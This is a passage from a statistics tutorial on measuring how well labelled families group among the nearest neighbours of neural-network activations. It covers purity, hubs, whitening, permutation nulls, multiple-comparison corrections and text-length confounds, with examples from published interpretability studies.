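With a small $k$, each text's purity depends on very few neighbours and is noisy. A large $k$ brings in texts that are not close. In the example, going from two neighbours to three lowers purity from 0.625 to 0.5. With seven neighbours, every text is compared with all the others, and purity is 3/7 however the labels are arranged. Purity always equals chance when $k=n-1$, so even a strong pattern disappears if $k$ is large enough.

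Family size also limits purity. A text in a family of 12 has only 11 possible neighbours from its own family, so with $k=30$ its purity cannot exceed 0.37. A researcher comparing families should therefore keep $k$ well below the size of the smallest one. Otherwise small families will look poorly grouped just because they are small.

Stepurko and Laulainen set $k$ to 394 for whole crystals, the square root of the number of crystals, and to 10 for individual atoms and their control tests. They kept $k$ the same at every layer, so a change in purity from layer to layer is not due to $k$. But scores from 394 neighbours and from 10 measure organisation at very different scales, so they aren't directly comparable.

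Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, report purity for several values of $k$ in models that process both text and images and send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. They also scored the same activations under alternative labellings, each with 12 equal-sized categories, so chance was about 1/12 for each. Text tokens had purer neighbourhoods by part of speech than by source dataset, while image patches had purer neighbourhoods by source dataset than by average colour or position in the picture.

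Comparing labellings with each other is more informative than comparing one labelling with chance, because it shows which one fits the neighbourhoods best. However, patches of the same picture always share a dataset label, so if they are also each other's nearest neighbours, they raise the dataset score without showing that the model groups pictures by subject.

### Families of unequal size

Suppose one family has 900 texts and another has 100. Under random labels, the large family's texts would have a purity of 0.90 and the small family's 0.10, which average to a chance purity of 0.82 across all texts. A measured purity of 0.85 then gives a corrected score of only 0.17. The large family also dominates the average, so the small family could be completely scattered without much effect on the total.

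One remedy is to average the family purities with equal weight for each family, although a small family's purity is a noisier estimate. With $C$ families, the average expected by chance is $(n-C)/(C(n-1))$, which depends on the number of families but not on their relative sizes. In the example of 900 and 100 texts, it is just under 0.5. Each family's purity is usually worth reporting alongside the average, since one very pure family can hide several that are no better than chance.

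### Distance, centring and whitening

Euclidean distance depends on both the length and the direction of the vectors, while cosine similarity depends only on direction. Two activations that point the same way but differ in length therefore have a cosine similarity of 1, even if the Euclidean distance between them is large. If the researcher rescales every vector to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors, so both measures give the same neighbours.

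Centring means subtracting the average vector from every activation. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosine similarities a great deal. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we add 10 to every coordinate, they become (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their similarity is 0.995, even though they are no closer together.

Stepurko and Laulainen saw this effect in ORB-v3. The average cosine similarity between atoms rose from 0.165 in one layer to 0.392 in another, although the two layers had almost identical Euclidean neighbourhoods. The mean vector nearly doubled in length, from 3.2 to 6.0, while the spread around it barely changed. When they used neighbours to predict properties of the crystals, cosine and Euclidean distance gave scores within 0.007 of each other in 17 of 18 cases. The choice of distance may matter more for language-model activations,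 since Ning and colleagues found tokens with far longer vectors than the rest.

A few directions with very large variance can also determine which texts count as neighbours. Whitening prevents this by giving every direction the same variance. It projects the centred activations $X_c$ onto the principal components $W$ and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that $Z = X_cW\Lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\Lambda$ holds the variances.

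Stepurko and Laulainen used whitening to check whether dominant directions explained why crystals of the same crystal system (one of seven symmetry classes) were often not neighbours. Their corrected purities, with $k=10$, were:

| Property | Network | Euclidean | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal system | ORB-v3 | 0.458 | 0.464 |
| Crystal system | UMA-S | 0.424 | 0.503 |
| Metal or insulator | ORB-v3 | 0.724 | 0.698 |
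| Metal or insulator | UMA-S | 0.739 | 0.689 |
| Magnetic or not | ORB-v3 | 0.642 | 0.641 |
| Magnetic or not | UMA-S | 0.659 | 0.663 |

Whitening lowered purity in three of the six cases, and the largest gain was 0.079, so dominant directions are not the main reason for the weak grouping by crystal system. The activations nevertheless contain information about crystal system. A classifier trained on UMA-S activations identified it with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is at most 1) of 0.82, whereas a vote among the ten nearest neighbours reached only 0.58. Low purity is evidence about how the points are arranged, but a trained classifier may still be able to recover the label.

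When there are fewer texts than coordinates, as is common with language models, full whitening places all the texts at exactly the same distance from one another, whatever the data. If 384 nouns described by 4,096 numbers each were fully whitened, rounding error would determine which nouns were neighbours, and purity would be meaningless. The crystal study did not have this problem because it had far more crystals than coordinates. With a few hundred texts, it is safer to keep a small number of principal components and whiten only those.

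Reducing the number of dimensions also changes purity. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* measured purity among nouns in two settings. In one, purity was 0.477 with all 300 dimensions of the word embeddings, 0.461 with 100 dimensions shared by every part of speech, and 0.484 with 100 dimensions chosen for nouns. A difference of 0.02 between two language models could easily come from a preprocessing choice like this.

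### Hubs

In high-dimensional data, a few points often turn up among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for measuring the problem, calls them hubs, and calls points that are nobody's neighbour antihubs. To find them, one can count how many neighbour lists each point appears in, as *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) does:

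$$O_k(x) = |\{y : x\in N_k(y)\}|$$

The average of $O_k$ is always $k$, since every point adds one to the counts of exactly $k$ neighbours. In high dimensions the counts become very uneven, with many near zero and a few far above $k$.

Hubs arise because distances become similar as the number of dimensions grows. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) drew points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 300 dimensions and measured 10,000 distances. Most were around 25 and none were below 20. When distances are this similar, a point slightly closer to the overall mean than the rest is also slightly closer to nearly every other point, so it becomes a neighbour of many. The point that Bergam and colleagues added at the mean of their data was an extreme case.

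The same near-equality makes the neighbour lists fragile, as Huang, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) also note in *MAPLE*. A little noise can replace many of a text's neighbours, but this affects purity only if the new neighbours belong to different families from the old ones.

A hub's label counts once for every neighbour list it appears in. A hub from family A raises the purity of the A texts near it and lowers the purity of nearby texts from other families, so a handful of points can make some families appear better grouped than others. Hubs do not change chance purity, but when families differ in size, hubs make purity vary more between random labellings, because a hub that receives the largest family's label matches many of its neighbours. When families are the same size, this effect nearly disappears, because every label matches the same share of the other texts.

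One family can contain all the hubs. Suppose two large families of equal size share a centre in a space of many dimensions, but the texts in family A lie closer to it than those in family B. Random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two texts is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. Every text's nearest neighbours are then A texts. Purity is close to 1 for A and close to 0 for B, so the average is about 0.5, the value expected by chance. Separate scores for each family reveal a clear difference that the average hides.

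*Mitigating dimensionality effects with robust graph constructions for testing* (2023) studied a case in which one distribution had slightly more variance than the other. The neighbour counts became more uneven as the number of dimensions rose from 5 to 10 to 50, and the hubs substantially affected tests based on neighbours.

Some corrections reduce hubs by adjusting the distances. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) tried one on embeddings of words that listeners used to describe piano performances. With four neighbours per word and the ADA embedding model, 25 per cent of the places in the neighbour lists would have had to be reassigned for every word to appear equally often. The correction reduced this to 21 per cent. But in a test where it was set for eight neighbours, the correction made retrieval of matching descriptions worse for smaller neighbourhoods. So it seems best to report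 purity before and after a correction, or to check whether purity changes when the few largest hubs are removed.

Another option is to count every text within a fixed radius as a neighbour. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* notes that hubs occur among $k$ nearest neighbours but not in fixed-radius neighbourhoods. However, isolated texts may have no neighbours, and the researcher then has to decide how to score them.

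### Near-duplicate texts

Prompts in interpretability studies often come from templates, so a text may have several near copies in its own family. Suppose there are 384 texts in six equal families, and each text has three near copies. If those copies are among a text's ten nearest neighbours, three of the ten will automatically match its family. Even if the other seven match only at the chance rate, purity will be about 0.41, far above the 0.164 expected from random labels. The score would show only that near copies resemble each other.

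Stepurko and Laulainen met the same problem with individual atoms. Each atom has the label of its crystal, so two atoms from the same crystal always match. They recomputed purity without neighbours from the same crystal, which had made up 6 to 9 per cent of all neighbours. Purity for crystal system fell from 0.454 to 0.390 in ORB-v3 and from 0.459 to 0.416 in UMA-S. Purity for the other properties fell by 0.02 to 0.04. Duplicates therefore explained a small part of the purity there, but they will explain much more of it in a set of prompts built from a few templates.

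The researcher can record each text's template, topic or source and exclude neighbours that share it. The researcher then has to exclude them from the chance formula as well. In the example with three copies, the formula becomes $(64-4)/(384-4)$, or about 0.158.

### Purity and the silhouette score

Purity depends only on how the other texts rank by distance from each text. Suppose each clump in the eight-text example were a separate family, and we moved the second clump to start at 6, 10 or 100. Purity with two neighbours would be 1 every time, while the silhouette score would rise from 0.71 to 0.83 to 0.98. Purity therefore does not distinguish a wide gap from a narrow one, which is why it was the same for Bergam and colleagues' impostor data as for the original.

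The silhouette score depends on how compact each family is as well as on the size of the gap between families. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a case in *Beyond Family Labels* where purity and the silhouette score disagree. Their network estimates a bird's three-dimensional shape from a photograph and summarises it in a shape code of 15 numbers. During training, they added a penalty that pulls together the codes of related species. They measured purity for 1,500 codes, using biological families as the labels and each code's ten nearest neighbours.

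| Penalty | Family purity | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | -0.042 |
| Weaker | 0.678 | -0.034 |
| Stronger | 0.725 | -0.018 |

Most of a bird's nearest neighbours belonged to its own family, and this share, the family purity, grew with the penalty. But the silhouette score stayed just below zero, so the average bird was about as far from the rest of its own family as from the nearest other family. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the families overlap substantially, and they describe the rise in purity as neighbourhoods tightening within families.

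The rise in purity may come more from tighter species than from tighter families, because photographs of the same species also count as members of the same family. The 6,464 training images cover only 17 species, so many of the matching neighbours are probably the same species, and the penalty pulls images of the same species together most strongly.

The silhouette can also be negative when the groups are well separated. Suppose family A has texts at 0, 1, 2 and at 20, 21, 22, while family B has texts at 10, 11 and 12. These form three well-separated groups, and purity with two neighbours is 1. But family A's average silhouette is -0.20, because half of family A lies on the far side of B from each A text. A topic that a model represents in two distinct senses could produce the same result.

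A high silhouette does not establish that there are gaps between groups. The 300 evenly spaced points in three colours described earlier have a silhouette of about 0.59, although the colours divide a continuous line. Reporting both measures helps, but neither directly tests for sparse regions between groups.

Stepurko and Laulainen looked for dense regions in the activations with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't use labels. Although purity for metals and insulators was above 0.7, the clusters hardly matched the materials' properties. The adjusted Rand index, which measures this agreement, was below 0.05 for most properties and layers and never above 0.13. The algorithm could find groups when they were distinct: in the earliest layers, it recovered the chemical elements from the activations of individual atoms, with an index of 0.99 for ORB-v3 and 0.78 for UMA-S. Stepurko and Laulainen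 conclude that properties vary smoothly across the activations.

The evidence is good against the idea that each property has its own group, but weaker against groups of any kind. HDBSCAN found hundreds of clusters and left 60 to 80 per cent of the points unassigned. Hundreds of clusters can't agree well with a division into two classes, even if each cluster contains only one class. In one UMA-S layer, the band gap (a property that separates metals from insulators) typically varied by 0.39 electronvolts within a cluster, compared with 1.51 overall.

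*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) reports a similar pattern in iGPT, a network trained without labels to generate images. In the middle layers, an image's neighbours tended to share its class, but the peaks in the density of the activations did not correspond to classes.

### The older statistical tests

Statisticians developed very similar measures for the two-sample problem of testing whether two sets of points come from the same distribution. Friedman and Rafsky (1979) joined all the points into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects every point, and counted the links between points from different samples. Few such links mean that the samples occupy different regions.

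For the eight texts, the tree links each text to the next one along the line. Three of its seven links (2 to 3, 3 to 10, and 10 to 11) join an A text to a B text. Under random labels, each link would join an A text to a B text with probability 4/7, so the expected number of such links is four. The families are slightly less mixed than expected by chance, which is consistent with their purity.

Schilling (1986) replaced the tree with nearest neighbours. According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), his statistic is the proportion of all nearest-neighbour pairs in which both points come from the same sample. This is family purity with two families. Henze (1988) worked out more of its mathematical properties and extended it to any number of samples. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* also cites simulations in which the test was less able to detect a real difference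 when the sample sizes were more unequal. This is another reason to use families of equal size.

*A General Asymptotic Framework for Distribution-Free Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests* (2015) summarises Schilling's main results for a fixed number of neighbours. If the samples come from the same distribution, the statistic is approximately normal for large samples. If the distributions differ in any fixed way, the probability that the test detects the difference approaches 1 as the samples grow.

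This sensitivity is useful for detecting any difference at all. But it also means that, given enough texts, purity will be reliably above chance whenever the families' activations differ in distribution, even if the families overlap heavily and differ only because one has longer texts.

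## Building a permutation null

A purity above the chance value may still be luck, because the formula for chance purity gives only the average over random labellings and not how much purity typically varies around it. Researchers usually estimate this variation by shuffling the labels many times and recording the purity each time. The resulting distribution is called a permutation null.

### The shuffle algorithm

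1. Find each text's $k$ nearest neighbours from the full activation vectors, and store the lists.
2. Compute purity with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels over the texts, keeping the family sizes fixed, and recompute purity from the stored lists.
4. Repeat step 3 $R$ times, and count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Call this number $r$.
5. Report
$$p=\frac{r+1}{R+1}$$

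The third step takes little computation, because the points and their neighbours never change. Each shuffle has to change both a text's own label and the labels of its neighbours. Otherwise, the program would compare shuffled labels with real ones and produce the wrong distribution. *EuclidFM* (2026), which describes a network that turns astronomical sources into vectors, follows this procedure but shuffles labels only among sources of similar brightness in the same part of the survey. After each shuffle, the new labels determine both which sources enter the average and which of their neighbours count.

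The p-value is valid if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every allowed reassignment is equally likely under the null hypothesis. This holds, for example, if the researcher sampled the texts independently and the activations have the same distribution in every family. The real labelling is then like one more random shuffle, and its purity is equally likely to take any rank among the $R+1$ scores.

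### Why the formula adds one

The p-value should be $(r+1)/(R+1)$ rather than $r/R$, where $r$ is the number of the $R$ shuffles that match or beat the data. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, $r$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $R$, so the probability that it is $b$ or less is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. The real labels therefore beat every shuffle by luck with probability $1/(R+1)$, but $r/R$ would give a p-value of zero in that case. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) formally proves the formula and notes that adding one counts the unshuffled labelling among the shuffles.

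The error is small for a single test but serious across many tests. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have an $r/R$ of exactly zero and stay significant under any correction for multiple tests. Testing every family at every layer of a large model carries the same risk.

With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is $1/201$, or about 0.005. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained a classifier on activations of Llama 3.3 70B to predict whether the model would ask for clarification instead of answering a request. From layer 16 onward, its accuracy beat all 200 shuffled runs, so each of those layers has the lowest possible p-value. Accuracy was 0.74 at layer 20 and 0.87 at its peak, but 200 shuffles are too few for the p-value to reflect that difference.

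A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles. More shuffles also make a borderline result more stable. If an unlimited number of shuffles would give a p-value of 0.05, an estimate from 200 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.015, so another run could easily give 0.03 or 0.07. With 10,000 shuffles, the standard error is about 0.002.

In small datasets, random shuffles sometimes repeat one another or reproduce the real labelling, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth give the example of two groups of five, which can be labelled in 252 ways. If none of 100 random shuffles reaches the observed score, the exact p-value is 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099.

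### All 70 relabellings of the eight texts

For the eight texts at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13, there is no need to sample. Four of the eight labels are A, so there are $\binom{8}{4}=70$ possible labellings, and we can compute the purity of each with $k=2$:

| Purity | Number of labellings |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.625 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.375 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 16 |

The average purity is 3/7, the chance value from the formula. Purity is 1.0 only for the two labellings in which each clump contains a single family. It is 0.625 for the eight in which each clump contains one stray at one of its ends. The real labelling is one of these eight, with strays at 3 and 10.

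Ten of the 70 labellings score at least 0.625, so the p-value is 10/70, or about 0.14. Adding one to both counts is unnecessary here because the 70 labellings already include the real one. By the usual standard of 0.05, this is no evidence that the families are related to the positions of the points.

Yet the points form two groups, with a gap of 7 between them and gaps of 1 within each. Shuffling moves the labels but not the points, so the two groups are there in all 70 cases. The permutation test therefore concerns the labels and can't show whether there is a gap. The 300 evenly spaced points in three colours have no gaps, but none of a realistic number of shuffles would come near their purity, so the p-value would be the lowest possible.

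The p-value is also large because there are only eight texts. Even a perfect match between families and clumps would have a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. If each clump had 40 texts, with 30 from one family and 10 from the other, fewer than one shuffle in 50,000 would split the families at least that unevenly.

The test is also meaningless if the labels came from the activations, as the ten k-means groups did in Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion study. K-means groups would have far higher purity than any shuffle of their labels, even in a cloud of points with no cluster structure.

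### Repeating every step that used the labels

An ordinary PCA, t-SNE or UMAP map depends only on the activations, so shuffling the labels doesn't change it. Anyone measuring purity in the map as well as in the full vectors can therefore compute the map once and reuse it for every shuffle. Centring, whitening and the choice of distance can also stay fixed, as long as nobody chose them by looking at the purity they gave.

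Any step that used the labels has to be rerun for each set of shuffled labels. A supervised map, for example, pulls texts with the same label together, and it would do so even if the labels were shuffled. If the researcher builds the map from the real labels and shuffles only afterwards, the comparison favors the real labels because the map was fitted to them.

In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions in 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to institutions and nations. They averaged the activations for each role and drew an axis from the mean of the two lowest levels to the mean of the two highest. In Qwen3-8B, the roles' positions along this axis had a rank correlation of 0.947 with their levels.

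The levels determined the axis, so some of that correlation is automatic. With 75 points in thousands of dimensions, an axis drawn between the means of any two sets of roles will tend to separate those sets. The evidence for the ordering looked strong when Qin and colleagues kept the axis fixed and shuffled the levels, but the rank correlation was no longer significant when they rebuilt the axis from the shuffled levels each time.

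This does not refute their finding. The axis also nearly coincides with the first principal component, which PCA finds without labels, and this alignment did pass the permutation tests. In a separate experiment with matched roles in eight domains, such as healthcare and housing, they built the axis from seven domains and tested it on the eighth. The average rank correlations were between 0.887 and 1. Testing on new data is often better than using a more elaborate null, because the new labels had no part in building the axis.

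Choosing the best of many results also uses the labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a medical question is correct, scored by AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). With shuffled training labels, the average score over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer averaged about 0.56 across four models and four styles of question, and reached 0.622 in one case. Classifiers trained on the real labels scored between 0.71 and 0.77, so the finding holds up, but a best-layer score of 0.6 would have been weak evidence.

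In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured how often selection of this kind produces a false alarm in Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structures. At each of its 48 layers, they trained a classifier to identify the residues (the amino acids in a protein's chain) that line a binding pocket. They then shuffled the labels 100 times, retraining the classifier at every layer after each shuffle. They set each layer's threshold at the fifth-highest of its 100 shuffled scores, which a chance score should exceed at most about 5 per cent of the time.

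To check the thresholds, they compared each shuffled run with those built from the other 99. About 70 per cent of the shuffled runs exceeded the threshold at one or more layers, so a researcher who scanned the layers and reported the first success would usually find one even with meaningless labels. Requiring three consecutive layers above the threshold lowered the rate to between 12 and 17 per cent, and requiring five lowered it to between 4 and 7 per cent. The real labels exceeded the threshold at all 48 layers, so the conclusion that the activations carry information about pockets did not depend on the choice of rule.

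If the 48 layers had been independent, about 91 per cent of shuffled runs would have exceeded a threshold in at least one layer. The rate was lower because adjacent layers have similar activations and tend to succeed or fail together. To preserve this similarity, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used the same shuffle at every layer. Shuffling each layer separately would have made long sequences of false successes look much rarer than they are.

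### The maximum-statistic correction

For purity, the simplest correction is to treat the maximum itself as the statistic. Suppose the researcher computes purity at every layer $\ell$ and reports the highest. In each shuffle $b$, the program applies the same shuffled labels at every layer and also keeps the highest:

$$M_b=\max_{\ell} P_\ell^{(b)}$$

The test then compares the observed maximum with $M_1,\dots,M_R$, using the same formula for the p-value. The maximum can also run over several values of $k$, random seeds for the map, or families. If someone tried four values of $k$ at 40 layers and reported the best combination, each shuffle has to cover all 160 combinations. When purity varies more between shuffles at some layers than at others, the noisiest layers will dominate the maximum unless each layer's purity is standardized first, by subtracting its mean across shuffles and dividing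 by its standard deviation across shuffles.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied this correction to a much larger search. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder for the model Qwen3-1.7B had about 32,000 features. They compared replies to introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", with replies to practical ones, such as requests for recipes. The introspective set included only replies that used words from a list of mental and philosophical terms.

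For each feature, they subtracted its average activation in the practical replies from its average in the introspective ones. The largest difference was 31.55. The largest of 32,000 differences would look large even if the two sets of replies were interchangeable, so they reassigned the replies to the sets at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima had a mean of 1.43, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 3.34, and none reached 31.55. The p-value is therefore 1/201.

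The same null applies to every other feature in the search. The feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked first by a different score had a difference of 11.87, also far above the interval for the shuffled maxima. They used raw differences because the spread across features is small when the labels are random, so dividing by it made the shuffled scores larger than the real one.

If a researcher decided which texts count as a family after looking at a coloured map, a program cannot repeat that decision for each shuffle. The researcher then needs new texts, labelled by a rule written down before anyone sees their activations. Similarly, a researcher can choose a layer using half the texts and test purity on the other half. This leaves less data for the test but needs no special null. Averaging over random seeds instead of picking one also avoids the problem. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization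 of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), for example, averages its score over several splits of the data and uses the same splits in each of its 200 shuffles.

### Texts that are not independent

Exchangeability usually fails when texts come in related sets. Paraphrases of one sentence, texts from one template and tokens from one document have similar activations and often share a label. Shuffling labels across individual texts then gives different labels to near-identical texts that share a label in the real data.

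Suppose there are two families of six templates, and each template has ten texts. The ten texts from a template lie very close together, and the positions of the templates are unrelated to their families. With $k=5$, all of a text's neighbours come from its own template, so purity is 1. If we shuffle the 120 labels individually, purity will be around 59/119, or 0.50, and no shuffle will come close to 1. The p-value will be as low as the number of shuffles allows, even though family has no relationship to position.

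If we instead shuffle the family labels over whole templates, all ten texts from a template get the same label. Purity is then 1 in every shuffle, so the p-value is 1. This is correct, because the data contain no evidence about the families. To get evidence, we would have to exclude neighbours from the same template, compute purity from the remaining neighbours, and shuffle the labels over whole templates.

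When all members of a group share a label, researchers should shuffle the labels across whole groups. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) does this to test whether object placement differs between room types. It reduces each room to one row of summary numbers and shuffles the room-type labels across rooms, so a room with many objects still counts once.

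Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled individual replies rather than whole prompts. They used 20 introspective and 20 practical prompts, with 100 replies to each. Replies to the same prompt resemble one another, so the 200 shuffled maxima are probably too low and too similar. Shuffling whole prompts would give a wider null distribution. The observed maximum is 22 times the null mean, so their conclusion would probably still hold, but the test they ran does not establish this.

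Shuffling whole groups can also reveal how little data a study has. With two families of three templates each, there are only 20 ways to assign the families to templates. Swapping the names of the two families leaves purity unchanged, so at least two of the 20 assignments match the observed score, and the p-value cannot be below 0.1. With four templates per family the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029, and with five it is 2/252, or 0.008. Adding more texts from the same templates would not lower these minimums.

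When labels vary within groups, the permutation should shuffle them only within each group. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used this scheme for proteins, since every protein has both pocket residues and other residues. They shuffled the pocket labels separately within each protein, which preserved its number of pocket residues. Shuffling across proteins would have changed these counts, which they argue would make the null too easy to beat for reasons unrelated to the activations.

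A shuffle may also need to keep related texts together within a larger group. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) labels the texts in its scenarios by whether the evidence favours a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns the wrong target. For each scenario, it draws one random permutation of the four labels, which might turn every "favours" into "challenges", and applies it to every text, so texts that shared a label before the shuffle still share one afterwards. If the choice of the classifier's settings depended on the labels, it also repeats that choice within each of its 1,000 shuffles.

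This scheme would suit the emotion stories of Sofroniew and colleagues. Within each topic, a program could shuffle the emotion labels among the groups of 12 stories written for the same emotion, giving every story in a group the same label. Each shuffle would preserve the topics and the resemblance between stories written from the same request.

Adjacent tokens in a document have related activations, and many labels come in runs. A label for quoted speech, for example, covers whole stretches of text. Shuffling token labels individually within the document would break up these runs and make the real labels' clustering look more significant than it is. One remedy is to shift the whole sequence of labels along the document by a random number of tokens, moving labels that pass the end back to the beginning. This keeps the runs intact, except where the two ends of the document meet.

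### Effect size

Because a p-value depends heavily on the number of texts, a researcher needs a separate measure of how strongly the families are grouped, such as corrected purity. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, the networks saw pictures of 384 nouns in six categories. The p-values come from 2,000 shuffles among words of similar length:

| Network | Purity | Corrected purity | p-value |
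|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | 0.223 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
| DINOv3-H | 0.269 | 0.13 | 0.0005 |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.308 | 0.17 | 0.0005 |
| Untrained network | 0.183 | 0.02 | 0.039 |

The three trained networks each had higher purity than every shuffle, so they share the lowest possible p-value, 1/2001. But corrected purity is more than twice as high for DINOv3-7B as for DINOv3-L, and all three values are low. An embedding model trained on text reached a purity of 0.711 on the same nouns, or 0.65 after correction. Even the untrained network's purity was significant at the 0.05 level, though it was less than 0.02 above chance.

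The distance from the null in standard deviations grows with the number of texts as well as the size of the effect, so it cannot replace an effect size. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a classifier of brain recordings scored an AUROC of 0.793. The average over 100 shuffles of the labels was 0.502, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the real score was 29 standard deviations above the null. The p-value was 0.0099, the lowest that 100 shuffles allow. According to the paper, such tests establish that the score depends on the labels but do not rule out confounds.

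P-values from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* makes this point about sets of layouts with different numbers of rooms, and compares the size of the variation instead, with an interval around each estimate. An interval for purity can be found by repeatedly sampling the texts with replacement and recording the average purity each time. These averages should use the purities already computed from the full set, because recomputing neighbours within a sample would count duplicate copies of a text as matches.

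If the texts are related, the samples should consist of whole groups of related texts. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues sampled families of related proteins instead of individual proteins, their intervals became roughly twice as wide.

Some labels are numbers, such as the intensity of an emotion, and have no families to count, so Stepurko and Laulainen divide the average standard deviation of the label among a point's neighbours by its standard deviation in the whole dataset. The ratio is small when neighbours have similar values and close to 1 when they are no more alike than points in the dataset as a whole. With few neighbours, even random labels give a ratio somewhat below 1, because small samples tend to understate the standard deviation. The observed ratio should therefore be compared with the ratio that the same shuffle algorithm produces.

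### Nulls for other hypotheses

Shuffling labels tests only whether the labels are related to the activations. Other claims need other kinds of randomisation:

| What the researcher randomises | What a score beyond the null supports |
|---|---|
| Family labels, over the texts | The families are related to the activations |
| Each column of the activation matrix, separately | The coordinates depend on one another, possibly because there are groups |
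| The points themselves, drawn from a smooth cloud of similar shape | The activations are more clumped than that cloud |
| The network's weights | Training contributed to the result |

A result can be significant under one of these nulls but not another. The eight texts would differ significantly from points drawn from a smooth distribution with a single peak, if there were enough of them, but a test that shuffles their family labels would not give a significant result.

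The right randomisation also depends on the statistic. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, shuffles labels to estimate how accurately linguistic features would predict them by chance. To measure how far two sets of feature weights overlap, it shuffles the order of the features in one set. Zero would be the wrong baseline here because overlap cannot be negative, so even unrelated sets have some.

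Claims about what a model uses require a null for interventions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features at once in Qwen3-1.7B and found placeholder text in 7 of 72 replies. Random directions that distorted the activations by about as much produced it in 6 of 2,400 replies, which is good evidence that the damage depends on the direction. But the random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so the experiment compares two kinds of disturbance, and the random directions cannot stand in for an undisturbed model.

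## How text length, shared words and format produce apparent families

A plain shuffle of the labels can't rule out text length, shared words or a common format as the cause of high family purity, so a researcher has to work out how each one changes the activations and then measure that effect.

### Text length under mean pooling

In many language models, the first token of a text has a far larger activation than the other tokens. Let $M$ be the norm of that activation (the length of the vector) and $u$ its direction, and suppose both are the same for every text. If the read-out is the mean over a text's $T$ tokens, the text's vector is

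$$\bar h = \frac{M}{T}\,u + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=2}^{T} h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the activation of token $t$. The first term depends only on how many tokens the text has. To take invented numbers, let $M$ be 1,000, and let the other tokens' activations scatter independently around zero with a norm of 20. The first term is then 100 for a text of 10 tokens and 25 for a text of 40. The second term has a norm of about 6 in the short text and 3 in the long one. Texts of 10 and 40 tokens therefore form two groups with a wide gap between them, whatever they are about.

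The effect is largest among short texts, because $M/T$ changes fastest there. Going from 10 tokens to 11 moves a text by 9.1, while going from 200 to 201 moves it by 0.02. But longer texts are affected too. With the same numbers, 120-token stories about joy lie at 8.3 along $u$ and 200-token stories about grief at 5.0. The expected squared distance is 6.6 between two joy stories, 4.0 between two grief stories and 16.4 between one of each. Nearly all of a story's nearest neighbours would come from its own family, even if the stories were filled with random words.

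Length can also hide a family. If some texts in a family have 10 tokens and the rest have 40, the first term splits the family in two.

Rescaling every vector to length 1 doesn't usually help, because the first token's share of the average, and therefore the average's direction, still depends on $T$. Leaving the first token out of the average does remove the term. The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues avoided the problem because its averages start at the fiftieth token.

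A second effect remains after that, because the squared scatter of an average over $T$ tokens is proportional to $1/T$, so short texts vary more than long ones. With 10 or 40 ordinary tokens per text and the same norm of 20, the expected squared distance is 80 between two short texts, 50 between a short and a long one, and 20 between two long ones. Every text's nearest neighbours are then long texts. If one family is short and the other long, purity is close to 1 for the long family and close to 0 for the short one, the same pattern that arises when one family contains all the hubs. A researcher who looked only at the long family would think it was a tight cluster.

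### The first token in current models

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested how general the first-token effect is in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of vocabulary items produced an outsized activation when they came first in a text, but rarely did so in later positions.

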